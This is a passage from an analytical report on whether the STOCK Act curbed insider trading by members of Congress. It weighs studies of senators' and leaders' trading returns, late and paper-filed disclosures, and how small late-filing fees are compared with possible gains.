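| $1,000 | 52 | −39.9% | −17.6% |
| $15,000 | 44 | −24.9% | −1.8% |
| $50,000 | 17 | −29.8% | −6.0% |
| $100,000 | 5 | −29.0% | −5.7% |
| $250,000 | 3 | −19.8% | +3.9% |
| All | 121 | −32.1% | −9.2% |

The 52 smallest sales account for about four-fifths of the 9.2 points. That weakens the case that senators traded on inside information, because a senator who had learned something alarming about a company would presumably sell more than a few thousand dollars' worth of its shares.

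But the last column is a poor measure of what a pandemic warning was worth, because the briefing concerned the whole economy and abnormal returns leave out market-wide falls. A senator who sold $50,000 of stock in the third row avoided a loss of about $15,000, of which the abnormal return includes only $3,000. The doubling of sales is therefore better evidence than the 9%, though the count includes senators who did not attend the briefing and sales from the middle of March, when the pandemic was already front-page news.

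The Justice Department cleared Loeffler, Inhofe and Feinstein in May 2020 and ended its inquiry into Burr in January 2021. All four knew they would have to report their trades within 45 days. If any of the sales drew on the briefing, the reporting requirement failed to deter those sales when the information was most valuable.

### How much senators traded

The evidence on trading volume looks better for the Act. In *The Impact of the STOCK Act on Stock Trading Activity*, a study for the campaign group Public Citizen, Holman (2017) counted the transactions in senators' annual and termination reports. The total fell by two-thirds, from 7,582 in 2010 to 2,475 in 2015. Senators report values as ranges, and the total value fell from between $399 million and $1.5 billion to between $105 million and $337 million. Holman concluded that the Act had "a dramatic impact".

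Belmont and colleagues' count, from the new trade reports, does not show the same steady decline.

| Year | Transactions in senators' annual reports (Holman) | Senators' trades in listed stocks (Belmont and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 7,712 | |
| 2010 | 7,582 | |
| 2011 | 9,869 | |
| 2012 | 4,955 | 465 (part of the year) |
| 2013 | 3,686 | 1,256 |
| 2014 | 2,757 | 2,275 |
| 2015 | 2,475 | 1,057 |
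| 2016 | | 738 |
| 2017 | | 1,139 |
| 2018 | | 1,329 |

The second count is smaller partly because it leaves out bonds and funds and merges a senator's trades in the same stock on the same day. But these differences don't explain why one count fell by a quarter between 2013 and 2014 while the other rose by 81%. Belmont and colleagues had no explanation for the increase. By their count, senators traded slightly more in 2018 than in 2013, so if the Act reduced trading, the reduction had probably stopped growing by then.

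A few heavy traders can also move these totals. Five senators made just over half of the trades in Belmont and colleagues' sample. One of them, Kay Hagan, made 1,073 trades and left the Senate in January 2015 after losing her seat. When a trader like her leaves, the total falls even if the remaining senators trade as much as before.

The size of the decline also depends on the starting year. The biggest drop came between 2011, an unusually busy year, and 2012. *Detecting Information Channels in Congressional Trading via Temporal Graph Learning* (2026) cites research finding that members trade more when economic policy is uncertain, and in 2011 Congress came close to refusing to raise the government's debt limit. Some of the drop could therefore be a return to calmer conditions. But trading in 2015 was also far below 2009 and 2010 levels, so one unusual year can't explain the whole decline.

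Holman himself points out that the Act's main aim was to reduce insider trading, and a fall in the number of trades does not necessarily mean fewer informed ones. Members of both chambers still reported $706.37 million in stock trades in 2024, according to Pathak and Feller's *Buy Law, Sell High*.

### What else could explain the change

The Act confirmed that insider-trading law covers Congress, which might have made members more careful, although lawyers would say this changed little. Eggers and Hainmueller note that the head of enforcement at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, told Congress in December 2011 that members had never been exempt. But *60 Minutes* had just told millions of viewers that they were exempt. A member who believed the broadcast would have seen the Act as a new criminal risk, and might have stopped trading even if Congress had required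 no reports.

Some evidence on hedge funds suggests that the ban mattered. Meng Gao and Jiekun Huang compared funds that had hired lobbyists with funds that hadn't, and the Sunlight Foundation, in *New research indicates STOCK Act might be working* (2014), interpreted their results as a sign that the Act was making a difference. If the well-connected funds lost an advantage, it was probably because members and staff became more careful about whom they told. Disclosure can't easily explain the loss, because the Act requires reports of members' own trades but not of hedge funds' trades, and Congress had dropped a proposal to make political intelligence firms register. The comparison is also better than any in the research on members, because the funds without lobbyists show what would have happened without the ban.

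The STOCK Act had nine House co-sponsors before the *60 Minutes* broadcast and 61 within a week, according to Northern Public Radio's *Congressional Stock Trades Get Scrutiny* (2011). Holman says the number reached 131 within days. Members therefore had a strong reason to trade less from November 2011, about eight months before the new reports began. The data can't separate the effects of the publicity and the reports well. Holman's totals are annual, so his 2012 figure combines six months of bad publicity alone with six months of both publicity and prompt reporting. Cherry, Heitz and Jens start from the broadcast, so they measure the effect of everything that followed it.

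This doesn't rule out an effect from disclosure, since journalists and researchers were already using members' annual reports before the Act. Ziobrowski's two studies used those reports, and Belmont and colleagues suggest that the first may have discouraged members from trading on private information after 2004. If so, the chance that someone would eventually examine their trades restrained members, and shortening the deadline from sixteen months to 45 days may have added less than the Act's sponsors hoped.

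Every member became subject to the new rules at about the same time, so researchers have no similar legislators to compare them with. This is a particular problem for *Did Politicians Use Non-Public Macroeconomic Information in Their Stock Trades?* (Karadas, Schlosky and Hall, 2021), which examined whether members knew where the whole economy was heading. The study tested whether members' net buying or selling in one month predicted the market's return in the next. In the data up to March 2012, a typical rise in buying (one standard deviation) went with a market return 1.73% higher. When the study added trades up to the end of 2014, the figure fell to 0.92%.

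One study concluded that the STOCK Act had curbed the use of private economic information, but it did not test the months after the Act separately because there were too few. The earlier period also included the crash of 2008, when advance knowledge of the economy would have been worth most. In the later period the market rose steadily, so members had much less to predict. A comparison with wealthy private investors over the same months would have shown whether those investors' foresight also declined.

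All these studies rely on the trades members chose to report. The measured returns are too low if members left out their best trades and too high if they left out embarrassing losses. Karadas and colleagues say the full extent of unreported trading may never be known.

Members can also pass information to people who don't have to report their trades. Representative Chris Collins sat on the board of an Australian drug company and learned that its main trial had failed. He kept his own shares but told his son. The son, the son's father-in-law and six others sold before the news came out, avoiding more than $768,000 in losses. Collins went to prison for it, but a researcher studying his reports would have found no suspicious sale. If the Act persuaded other members to pass on information instead of trading on it themselves, their returns would fall while the insider trading continued.

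### How large an advantage could the studies have missed?

Besides averaging individual trades, Belmont and colleagues tracked a portfolio of all the stocks senators had bought in the past year, weighted by trade size. Its return, adjusted for four factors, was −0.35 basis points a day, with a standard error of 1.71. The 95% confidence interval runs from −3.7 to 3.0 basis points a day, and the upper end adds up to about 7.6% over 252 trading days.

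So this test could not have ruled out an advantage of 7% a year, which is more than Ziobrowski's team reported for the House. By the same calculation, the stocks senators sold could have trailed the market by up to 5.9% a year without the test detecting it. According to Belmont and colleagues, Cherry, Heitz and Jens had found that senators avoided losses of 5.4% a year by selling. The test could have missed an advantage of that size, so it does not show that the advantage is gone.

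The average of individual trades is more precise. After a year, the stocks senators bought were 0.34% ahead of similar companies, with a standard error of 0.33, so the top of the 95% confidence interval is about 1%. This calculation gives each trade equal weight and treats it as separate evidence. But a senator who buys stock in six oil companies in one week has effectively made one bet, so the true interval must be wider, though probably not wide enough to include 12%.

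Even a precise average return is weak evidence about a small minority of trades. Suppose one purchase in twenty beat its benchmark by 10% over three months because the senator had inside information, and the other nineteen trailed by 0.8%, as amateur investors' purchases often do. The average would be a loss of 0.26%, almost exactly what Belmont and colleagues found. Sacerdote acknowledged this limit to the New York Times: "You cannot rule out that there's some serious insider trading going on" (quoted in Dartmouth's *Bruce Sacerdote Quoted in NYTimes*, 2022).

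### The 2013 amendment as a test

The April 2013 amendment should be a better test of disclosure than the Act itself, because it loosened the disclosure rules without changing the ban on insider trading. In Blau and colleagues' study, described earlier, members' 50 favourite stocks gained 0.81% or 0.92% around the signing, but only when measured against an equal-weighted index.

Blau and colleagues ran several checks to rule out coincidence. Because Obama signed the amendment on the day of the Boston Marathon bombing, they checked whether the gains came afterwards. Almost all of the gains came before the signing, and only 2 of 36 estimates for the days from the signing onwards were statistically significant. They then repeated the test for the same stocks on ten random dates, and for two random sets of 50 other companies on the original date, and found no significant gain in either case.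 Prices also rose more for stocks with many congressional owners relative to the company's size.

But the random companies, like the equal-weighted index, are a weak comparison because most listed companies are far smaller than those on members' list, which were worth about $130 billion on average. If large companies' shares did better than smaller companies' that week, the favoured stocks would beat both comparisons. A fairer test would have used 50 similarly large companies that few members owned.

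The effect is also implausibly large for such a small change in disclosure. A 0.81% gain at each of the 50 companies would have added roughly $53 billion to their combined value. Congressional staff no longer had to post their trades online, but members' own reports stayed online with the same deadline, and the searchable database that Congress cancelled was not due until the autumn.

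## Whether congressional leaders were constrained

The average member of Congress had little trading advantage for the STOCK Act to remove. Party leaders may have had a much larger one, because they decide which bills come to a vote and when, and companies have more reason to court them. In *"Captain Gains" on Capitol Hill*, a 2025 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, Wei and Zhou found that members' trades became far more profitable after the members joined the leadership.

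### Twenty leaders and their matches

Wei and Zhou gathered the stock trades of all members of Congress from 1995 to 2021. They counted twelve posts as leadership, including Speaker of the House, floor leader, whip (who rounds up a party's votes) and chair of a party's conference or caucus. According to Dinerstein's summary, *The Congressional Stock Portfolio*, 47 people held one of these posts, and 20 of them traded stocks both before and after taking it. Wei and Zhou matched each of the 20 to an ordinary member of the same party, chamber and sex, with a similar age and length of service.

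This design compares leaders' investing before and after their promotion. If leaders were simply more skilled investors, they would have done well before promotion too, but "before they became leaders, they didn't do very well", Wei said in the Washington Examiner's *Lawmakers get nearly 50% stock-picking boost after joining leadership, study finds*. Comparing leaders with the matched members shows how much of any later improvement came from things that affected everyone, such as a rising market or growing experience.

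For each trade, Wei and Zhou calculated the abnormal return from holding the stock for a fixed period, such as a year. They adjusted for the company's size, debt and profitability, and for the member's wealth, seniority and committee seats.

Before the promotions, future leaders and the members matched to them performed about equally, and both trailed simple benchmarks. Afterwards, the leaders outperformed the matched members, who improved little, by about 47 percentage points a year.

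### What 47 points means in dollars

The abstract gives the gap as 47 points, but Dinerstein quotes a passage from the paper that gives it as "up to 47", so 47 is probably the largest of several estimates. Over six months, the improvement was up to 29% on purchases and 24.5% on sales.

The 47 points measure the leaders' lead over their matches. If the matches kept trailing the market, the leaders' lead over the market was smaller. Suppose a future leader and her match both pick stocks that trail the market by 5%. If her picks beat it by 42% after she becomes a leader and his still trail it by 5%, the gap is 47 points.

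Forty-seven percentage points would be worth $7,050 over a year on a $15,000 purchase and $470,000 on a $1 million purchase. For sales, these amounts would be losses avoided.

The figure covers only the stocks that leaders traded, so it also doesn't mean that their fortunes grew by 47% a year, which would turn $1 million into $47 million in a decade. Much of a leader's wealth may be in property, funds or shares she has owned for years.

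Nancy Pelosi, who led the House Democrats until January 2023, shows how large the difference can be. *Nancy Pelosi's Stock Trading Record* (Manuel, 2026) uses her annual reports to reconstruct a hypothetical basket of her household's stocks. The basket grew about 18% a year from the end of 2015 to November 2026, against 14% for the S&P 500. The stocks her household bought beat that index by an average of 15 percentage points in the year after purchase. Her husband made at least 183 of the 197 trades she has reported since December 2014. Her office says she has no involvement in his trades, and the authorities have never charged either of them with insider trading.

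### Political influence

Wei and Zhou's first explanation is that leaders know what the government is about to do and can sometimes change it. Leaders' returns were much higher when their own party controlled the chamber, while control of the White House mattered much less. This is one of the paper's better tests, because a new majority gives a leader control of the chamber's calendar but doesn't make her a better judge of companies. However, the House changed hands only three times between the start of 1995 and the end of 2021, so the difference in returns could reflect whatever else was happening in the market in those years.

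Leaders also seem to have sold shares ahead of regulatory trouble. Ma (2025) reports in *Leaders in Congress outperform rank-and-file lawmakers on stock trades* that a company was more likely to face hearings, investigations or other regulatory action after leaders sold its shares. Their purchases did not predict such events, and neither did the same people's sales before they became leaders.

Companies won more federal contracts in the one to two years after leaders bought their shares. That alone is weak evidence, because a growing company would probably win more contracts anyway. But a larger proportion of the contracts were also sole-source, meaning the government awarded them without competition, which growth doesn't explain as easily. Companies did not lose contracts to a similar degree after leaders sold their shares. This fits influence better than foresight, since a leader who could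 only predict contracts should also have sold before losses. But leaders might also sell for ordinary reasons, such as needing cash, which would produce the same pattern.

The evidence on votes is harder to interpret. After a leader bought a stock, her party was more likely to support bills that helped the company and oppose bills that harmed it. The pattern was weaker for sales. The leader may have swayed her colleagues, bought because she knew how they would vote, or bought shares in an industry that her party already favoured.

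### Corporate access

The second explanation is that companies tell leaders things they don't tell other members. Sharing confidential information carries legal risks, so companies would probably reserve it for the politicians who can help them most.

After their promotion, leaders' stock trades did especially well in companies that had donated to their campaigns or had headquarters in their home states. The local knowledge any investor might have is unlikely to explain the home-state result, because leaders should have had it before their promotion.

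Wei and Zhou also separated news that executives control, such as a dividend increase, from news that surprises them, such as a lawsuit or a competitor's setback. Good news tended to follow leaders' purchases and bad news tended to follow their sales, but mainly when the news was the kind that executives would know in advance. Skilled analysis of public information should help leaders predict both kinds, so this pattern is the best evidence that someone was tipping them off.

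Wei and Zhou do not claim to have proved illegal trading. They note a more innocent possibility, that leaders profit just from knowing which laws and regulations are coming. That would not explain how leaders foresaw dividends, and it is only partly innocent, because insider-trading law covers what members learn through their work.

### What changed for leaders after 2012

According to the paper, trading across Congress fell after the Act passed, which is consistent with Holman's count of senators' trades. A Cato Institute (2020) brief gives the same two-thirds fall as Holman, but its totals are identical to his, so it isn't a separate count.

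Wei and Zhou conclude that the Act has not eliminated leaders' advantage, but the Act may still have reduced it. If it had halved the gap from 60 points to 30, for example, leaders would still have a large advantage. Testing for a reduction would require comparing 20 people's trades before and after 2012, and only about a third of the study's period comes after that year.

The two findings suggest that a disclosure mandate can restrain ordinary insiders while failing to restrain the most powerful. This could be because a leader and a new member face the same deadline and the same small late fee, but the leader may give up far more by not trading. On this evidence, ordinary members were giving up very little, since their trades did no better than the market.

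However, the results exclude leaders who stopped trading. Only 20 of the 47 leaders traded both before and after taking their posts. Some of the other 27 may never have owned stocks, but others may have sold everything because they expected reporters to look at their portfolios, in which case disclosure worked on them. The 47-point figure therefore describes leaders who were willing to keep trading in public.

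There is also evidence that higher office can restrain politicians. *Power, Scrutiny, and Congressmen's Favoritism for Friends' Firms*, a working paper, compares politicians who narrowly won congressional elections with those who narrowly lost. After a win, the shares of companies connected to the politician's former classmates fell by 3.2% within a week. The paper attributes the fall to closer scrutiny, and its evidence for this comes from the spread of Craigslist, a classified-advertising site that took revenue from local newspapers. It studies friends' companies, not the politicians' own trades, so it doesn't contradict Wei and Zhou. But if scrutiny alone were enough to restrain members, leaders should be among the most restrained, since few others attract as much attention.

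Publicity may even have increased leaders' measured returns, because investors who copy a leader's purchases push up the price of shares she already owns. Dinerstein reports that an investor could have beaten expectations by copying leaders' trades, even after waiting for the reports. If so, prices had not fully adjusted by the time the reports came out, and the copying was too slow or too small to eliminate the leaders' profit. For Pelosi's household, however, Manuel found that the typical gain from copying was close to zero in the first three months after filing.

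### How much twenty people can show

Wei and Zhou reply to the objection that their sample is small by saying that they studied every leader who met their criteria. So they didn't pick a convenient sample, but 20 people can still do well by chance because stock prices are erratic.

A few heavy traders could also produce the whole result. If one leader made half of the group's trades and beat her match by 94 points, while the other 19 had no advantage, the average advantage across trades would be 47 points.

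A related problem is that ten purchases of the same stock in a month are really one bet. The paper addresses this with a calendar-time test, which, like Belmont and colleagues' portfolio test for senators, measures the return on a portfolio of all the stocks that leaders recently bought instead of the return on each trade. Leaders' abnormal returns still rose after their promotion, while their matches' returns stayed flat. Repeated trades are therefore an unlikely explanation, but one person's trades could still dominate the portfolio.

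The choice of benchmark matters here too. Pelosi's basket easily beat the S&P 500 but did no better than the Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by technology companies. Pelosi became Democratic whip in 2002, during the technology crash. Anyone who bought technology shares before and after that year would look like a poor investor who suddenly became a good one. Wei and Zhou's benchmark model should remove some of this effect, but they match members by age and party, not by the industries they invest in.

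The value ranges are a smaller problem, since they affect only calculations that use dollar amounts. Dong and colleagues use the midpoint of each range, so a $1,500 purchase counts as about $8,000. Missing data could matter more, because about two-thirds of the House trades they collected for 2014 to 2022 came from scanned files that software can't easily read.

The paper is still a working paper, so other economists may find errors in it. The direction of the result seems more believable than its size, because several tests point the same way. Even a gap of 10 or 15 points would be a large advantage.

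### Why the average member can still look ordinary

Wei and Zhou's result is compatible with the studies that find no advantage on average, including Chen and Sacerdote's. The twelve leadership posts account for about 2% of the 535 members. If leaders traded as often as everyone else and earned returns 47 percentage points higher, they would raise the average return across all trades by only about one point. Belmont and colleagues' estimate for senators is consistent with a difference of roughly that size.

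Trading is also so concentrated that an average may mostly reflect one household's trades. Skinner (2026), in *Khanna, Armstrong, McCaul*, reports an analysis by Georgetown University students of trades from January 2025 to October 2026. Representative Ro Khanna disclosed 4,787 of them, nearly 55% of all trades by House Democrats. Khanna says he doesn't trade stocks himself and has no control over the trust linked to his wife that held some of the shares. An average across House Democrats' trades in those months would reflect his family's investments more than those of the party's leaders.

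Eggers and Hainmueller's study is harder to reconcile, because they looked at leaders separately and found no reliable advantage between 2004 and 2008. They measured whole portfolios, including stocks that members had held for years, so profits on a few trades would have been diluted. There were also few leaders in those five years. Even so, a 47-point advantage on a substantial part of a portfolio should have been visible, which is another reason to doubt that leaders earned that much on most of their money.

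Other members may have an advantage too. Christensen, Jin and Walther (2026), in *Location Location Location*, find that some senators trade in the same industries and earn larger returns, especially if they belong to the same party, and infer that senators share private information. If leaders tip off colleagues, some of the matched members may have benefited, and the 47-point gap would understate the leaders' advantage. *Electoral Pressure and Strategic Disclosure of Congressional Trades* uses patterns in how members file their reports to identify a group who consistently trade more profitably than their peers. If most of that group are not leaders, power would explain less than Wei and Zhou suggest.

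Researchers could settle much of this by repeating the main estimate 20 times, leaving out a different leader each time. If the gap stayed large, no single trader would be responsible for it. Researchers could also check whether leaders lose their advantage when they step down, since inside access would fade but skill would not. To measure the STOCK Act's effect, they would need to compare leaders' returns before and after July 2012, include the scanned reports, and count the leaders who stopped trading.

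## Late, unreadable and conveniently timed reports

All of these estimates depend on members' own reports, and a member who wants to avoid attention can report a trade late, file on paper, or wait until after an election to report. Reporting late breaks the STOCK Act, but the other two are often legal. Members have done all three with few consequences, though it is much harder to tell how often they meant to hide something.

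### What a late report costs

Under the U.S. Code's *Failure to file or filing false reports*, a filer owes the $200 late fee only if the report arrives more than 30 days after the due date. A report due on 31 March can therefore arrive as late as 30 April without a fee. If a member never hears of her husband's purchase, the public could wait 105 days to learn of it without anyone owing a fee, because the 45-day reporting limit is followed by 30 days of grace and the Clerk's 30 days for posting.

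In the House, the fee rises for repeat offenders. According to the House Committee on Ethics' *FD Statement and PTR Late Fee Waiver Form* (2024), a member's first late trade report costs $200, however many trades it covers. The second, third and fourth each cost $200 for every month in which the member made a trade that was reported late. From the fifth onwards, the member owes $200 for each trade reported late, so 15 such trades cost $3,000. Roll Call's *Congress' Squishy Financial Disclosure Deadline* (2015) describes the same scale, so it predates the recent cases by a decade. A committee aide declined to tell Roll Call what would happen to a member who never filed.

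Outsiders can't easily count how often the committees waive the fee. A House member who wants a waiver submits the payment with a form explaining the circumstances, and the Clerk returns the payment if the committee agrees. The committee may grant a waiver only in "extraordinary circumstances". *Electoral Pressure and Strategic Disclosure of Congressional Trades*, a study by Danling Song, Amy Hutton and Susan Shu of Boston College, describes the fee as often waived but gives no figure. Some members who paid nothing may have filed within the 30-day grace period and so not needed a waiver.

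The penalties for deliberate concealment are much more severe. The Attorney General can sue anyone who "knowingly and willfully" falsifies a report or fails to file one. The maximum civil penalty was $71,316 in 2023, according to the House Committee on Ethics' *Launch of PTR Due Date Calculator and STOCK Act Reminder* (2023). Falsifying a report can also bring a year in prison, or up to five years under the general law on false statements. If an ethics committee has reasonable cause to believe that a member willfully failed to report, it must refer the member to the Attorney General.

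These penalties depend on proving intent, and a member's colleagues are the first to judge it. In early 2022, the independent office that screens complaints about House members referred Pat Fallon, Chris Jacobs, John Rutherford and Thomas Suozzi to the Ethics Committee over late trade reports. The committee dismissed all four cases that summer, citing a lack of clear evidence, according to a law firm's newsletter, *House Committee on Ethics Dismisses Four OCE Referrals* (2022). A member can usually blame a broker or say that a spouse made the trade. The committee holds members responsible for their reports even when someone else prepares them, but a member who made an honest mistake owes only the fee.

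### Who reported late in 2025 and 2026

NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, reported in *Three More Congressmen Violated the STOCK Act* that seven senators and 30 representatives broke the reporting rule in the year to August 2026. They make up about 7% of Congress and a larger share of the members who trade. The total excludes Representative Kevin Hern, whose office denies that he was late. Raw Story's *Busted* found at least 62 offenders in the 2023–2024 Congress, although some had broken other disclosure rules. The worst offender reported up to $8.5 million of trades as much as six and a half years late.

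Some of the lapses look careless rather than like attempts to hide a profit. Representative Ed Case failed to report seven purchases of Apple shares by his wife. According to NOTUS's *Reps. Ed Case and Rich McCormick Violated the STOCK Act*, he explained that they were automatic reinvestments of dividends, each just over the $1,000 threshold. Representative Derek Tran was about a year late in reporting a cryptocurrency sale that he thought was below the threshold. Representative Shri Thanedar's late reports included a sale at a loss, of shares that his wife had bought for $19,805 and sold for $16,410.

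Other cases are harder to excuse because of their size. Senator John Hickenlooper reported his wife's sale of between $500,000 and $1 million of Liberty Broadband stock nearly a year late. Senator Mike Rounds was more than five months late in reporting a sale worth between $1 million and $5 million, which his spokesperson attributed to an outside investment firm. Representative Michael Rulli, who sits on a committee that oversees telecommunications and drug safety, reported 22 trades late, in companies including Palantir, Pfizer and Nvidia, according to NOTUS's *An Ohio Congressman Violated the STOCK Act With 22 Late Disclosures*. In July 2026 he voted for a bill to stop members from buying individual stocks, which passed the House and went to the Senate.

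The small fee has not stopped repeat violations. Representative Rich McCormick had already reported up to $360,000 of purchases two years late when he missed another deadline in 2026. After his second violation, Thanedar told NOTUS that he would sell his individual stocks, but he then committed a third.

Outsiders generally learn whether a member paid the late fee only if the member tells them. The offices of Hickenlooper and Rounds did not answer when NOTUS asked, and the Senate Ethics Committee declined to comment. Senator Ron Wyden's spokesman said no penalty applied to a six-figure exchange of stock by Wyden's wife because the family had discovered it while preparing the annual report. The statute makes no exception for trades found that way, so the committee may have waived the fee. None of these articles mentions a prosecution of any late filer. Chris Collins went to prison for passing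 on a tip, not for failing to report a trade.

President Trump's late fees are easier to trace because ethics officials note them on his published reports. He paid $200 in August 2025, in March 2026 and again in May, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump misses deadline to disclose tens of millions of dollars* (2026). The May report covered February sales of Microsoft and Amazon shares worth between $5 million and $25 million each. On 29 June an official recorded another fee for his April trades on the U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *Periodic Transaction Report* (2026). The next day, a note on the office's *Executive Branch Personnel Public Financial Disclosure Report* (2026) recorded fees for trades he had left out of his earlier trade reports. He had paid on at least five occasions in under a year. In November he disclosed 751 trades from September, some apparently late, according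 to Mollman's *Trump Discloses Hundreds of Stock Trades, Including Nvidia, SpaceX* (2026).

The Trump Organization says that outside firms control the trades and that the family can't direct them. This could explain why the president didn't know about a trade when it happened, but not why he reported it late. According to JURIST's *Trump disclosure reveals repeated lapses under ethics laws* (2026), the May report listed more than 3,600 trades and showed that he had received notice of every one more than 30 days before reporting it.

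The Code of Federal Regulations' *Late filing fee* sets a flat $200 fee for each late report in the executive branch, so the fee for the May report was less than six cents a trade. Under the House scale, the fee for a fifth late report of that length would be $720,000. The Office of Government Ethics can't compel corrections or prosecute anyone, and the Justice Department, which can prosecute, answers to the president's appointees.

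### Waiting until after the election

If members reported trades late only through carelessness, lateness should not depend on the election calendar. Song, Hutton and Shu tested whether it does, using members' trades from 2013 to 2023, 13% of which were reported after the 45-day limit.

Among 88,115 trades by politicians running for re-election, those disclosed in the run-up to an election had returns about 0.4 percentage points lower, relative to a benchmark, than those the same people disclosed at other times. Trades disclosed before elections were also 2.3 percentage points less likely to be large or to involve defence, finance, health care or energy. The politicians may have held back the trades that looked worst, or they may have traded less cleverly while they were busy campaigning.

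A second test compares trades made at the same distance from election day, which separates the two explanations better. In election years, members were 4.6 percentage points more likely to disclose a trade after the election than after the matching date in other years. Song and her co-authors attribute this to members using the full 45 days the law allows. A member who buys shares on 1 October can often wait until mid-November, after the election, without breaking any rule.

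Trades made at least 45 days before an election should be disclosed before the vote. In election years, members were 0.6 percentage points more likely to miss the deadline and disclose afterwards. Among trades made in the three months before that 45-day cut-off, the difference was 0.8 points, but this estimate is less certain because it is based on 19,292 trades instead of 62,173. The patterns of legal and illegal delays were both stronger among members in close races and those from economically distressed districts.

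The illegal part of this effect is small. If about half of the 62,173 trades fell in election years, a difference of 0.6 percentage points means fewer than 200 extra trades reported late in eleven years. If 13% of the 88,115 trades in the first test were reported late, that is more than 11,000 trades. Elections would then explain about one late trade in sixty, and forgetfulness and disorganised paperwork could explain many of the others.

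But a few late reports can matter more than thousands of ordinary ones. Representative Mike Garcia sat on the House transportation committee and sold Boeing shares shortly before the committee released a critical report on the company. He disclosed the sale after the legal deadline, by which time he had narrowly won re-election and Boeing's share price had recovered. Voters could not take the sale into account, and when it became public it no longer looked like a clever trade. The timing doesn't prove that he planned the delay, but a member trying to hide a sale would have wanted the same result.

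### Trades on paper

Members can also report on time but on paper, in scanned reports that few people will read. Researchers call these unreadable filings. Anyone who files on paper in the House must mail or deliver a signed original with two photocopies, and the committee strongly encourages members to file online instead.

Dong and colleagues needed sixteen research assistants to type up the unreadable filings among 5,113 House trade reports from 2014 to 2022, and a second person checked each entry. They then compared the unreadable filings with the electronic ones.

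| | Unreadable filings | Electronic filings |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 1,581 | 3,532 |
| Members who filed them | 129 | 201 |
| Trades | 61,171 | 31,542 |
| Average trades per report | 38.7 | 8.9 |
| Trades for a spouse, child or joint account | 73% | 54% |
| Purchases' return relative to the market after 22 trading days | +0.125% | −0.128% |

The last row shows a gap of about 25 basis points. The paper trades beat the market by about half that amount, and the electronic ones trailed it by the other half. After adjusting for the stock, the month, economic news and the member's age, seniority and party, Dong and colleagues found that purchases in unreadable filings did better by 33 to 41 basis points over the next one to two months, or $50 to $62 on a $15,000 purchase.

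They interpret this as strategic concealment, arguing that a member who chooses the more laborious method must benefit from it. Unreadable filings also contained more family trades, and in larger amounts, which supports their case. However, family members didn't pick better stocks than the legislators. In unreadable filings, their purchases beat the market by 0.107% after 22 trading days, compared with 0.176% for the legislators' own purchases, and the difference could easily be chance.

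The way wealthy families manage their money could explain most of the table. A family may employ a manager who trades in several accounts, some of them in trust for the children, and sends the member's office a printed list each month. The office attaches the list to a paper form and delivers it just before the deadline. The report would be long, include many family trades and have a high total value, even if nobody wanted to hide anything. Some of the unreadable filings were typed or printed pages that the Clerk had scanned, not handwritten ones.

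This explanation doesn't account for the higher returns, but a few families with good managers might. Dong and colleagues compared different members with each other, and didn't test whether the same member reported better trades on paper than online. They could have, because at least 54 members must have used both methods. The table's counts of paper and online filers add up to more than the 276 members who filed reports. If the members who used both chose to report their best purchases on paper, the case for concealment would be much stronger. Otherwise, the higher returns would probably reflect who files on paper rather than which trades they choose to report there.

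Dong and colleagues also had an AI model score how hard each report was to read, since the least legible reports should hide the most. Profits tended to be higher in less legible reports, but the evidence was statistically weaker than in the comparison of paper and electronic filings. The researchers suggest that errors in the scores may explain this.

Song, Hutton and Shu also found that trades on paper were more profitable, though only once they left out the early years.

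| Years included | Average profit on paper trades minus electronic trades (basis points) |
|---|---|
| 2013–2023 | 5 |
| 2014–2023 | 9 |
| 2015–2023 | 14 |
| 2016–2023 | 19 |
| 2017–2023 | 25 |
| 2018–2023 | 27 |
| 2019–2023 | 24 |

The first two differences could be chance, and the third is borderline. Perhaps filing on paper was an ordinary habit in 2013, and as other members moved online, those who still used paper increasingly had a reason to. But they may also have owned different stocks. Dong and colleagues found that unreadable filings leaned towards large technology companies such as Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, and electronic ones towards companies such as Home Depot and Procter & Gamble. Technology shares did unusually well for much of this period, so a simple comparison of averages would favour paper filings.

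Belmont and colleagues found no such premium among senators. The three-month return on purchases changed by only one basis point when they left out paper reports. This is weaker evidence against a premium than it appears, because paper reports may have been too few to move the average. If a tenth of purchases were reported on paper, a premium of 40 basis points would change the overall return by only four basis points. But Belmont and colleagues' main benchmark adjusts for industry, which removes most of the advantage of having owned technology shares. The House researchers would need to repeat their tests against a similar benchmark.

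Dong and colleagues say that paper filers report later. Their graph shows a sharp cluster of unreadable filings around the 30th day after the trade, with no similar cluster among electronic filings. The cluster could come from members who wait as long as the law allows, or from offices that do their paperwork once a month.

Their statistical test is less convincing. It measures how many days before or after day 30 each report was filed, and unreadable filings were about 23 days closer to day 30 than readable ones. A report filed before day 30 can be at most 30 days away from it, so a gap that large probably reflects electronic reports that arrived months late. If so, paper filers were deliberately punctual, and the members who filed online included more of those who were months late.

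Dong and colleagues also looked for signs that members shared information before twelve major spending laws. Two members whose trades came from unreadable filings were about 10 percentage points more likely to have traded the same stock in the same direction in the 60 days before a law passed. Members with a stock in common also went on to sponsor about six more bills together. But long reports full of popular technology shares will overlap by chance, and adjusting for the amount each member traded may not remove the effect. The difference was about 3 points when the researchers counted only companies in industries the law affected. A smaller figure is expected with fewer companies to match, but it means most of the overlap had no obvious connection to the law.

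### The fee against the profit

The fee is small compared with the money involved. Suppose a member's paper report lists 39 trades, about the average in Dong and colleagues' data, and each is worth $12,000, roughly the typical size across their sample. If each trade did 35 basis points better than if it had been reported electronically, the advantage would be $42 a trade, or $1,638 for the report. This calculation favors the theory, because the estimate comes from purchases and a real report would also include sales.

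| When the House member files | Fee | Advantage left after the fee |
|---|---|---|
| On time, or up to 30 days late | $0 | $1,638 |
| More than 30 days late, first offence | $200 | $1,438 |
| Second to fourth offence, trades from two months | $400 | $1,238 |
| Fifth offence or later | $7,800 | −$6,162 |

The fee does not discourage filing on paper, because a paper report that arrives on time incurs no fee. It would discourage persistent lateness in the House if the committee charged the full amount. At $200 a trade, an advantage of 35 basis points covers the fee only on trades above about $57,000. An executive official would stay in the first two rows of the table no matter how often he filed late.

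However, the table can't show that filing late is profitable. A member who buys a stock that beats the market keeps the profit whether she reports it on time, late or never. By hiding the trade, she gains only the money she would have lost if it had been published promptly, which may be far less than $1,638.

Dong and colleagues' dollar figures need the same caution. They put the average profit over 22 trading days at $4,549 per legislator per month for trades in unreadable filings, against $1,398 for trades in electronic ones. Much of that gap exists because legislators reported more and larger trades on paper. Filing the same trades electronically would not have changed a member's profit.

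### Money or embarrassment?

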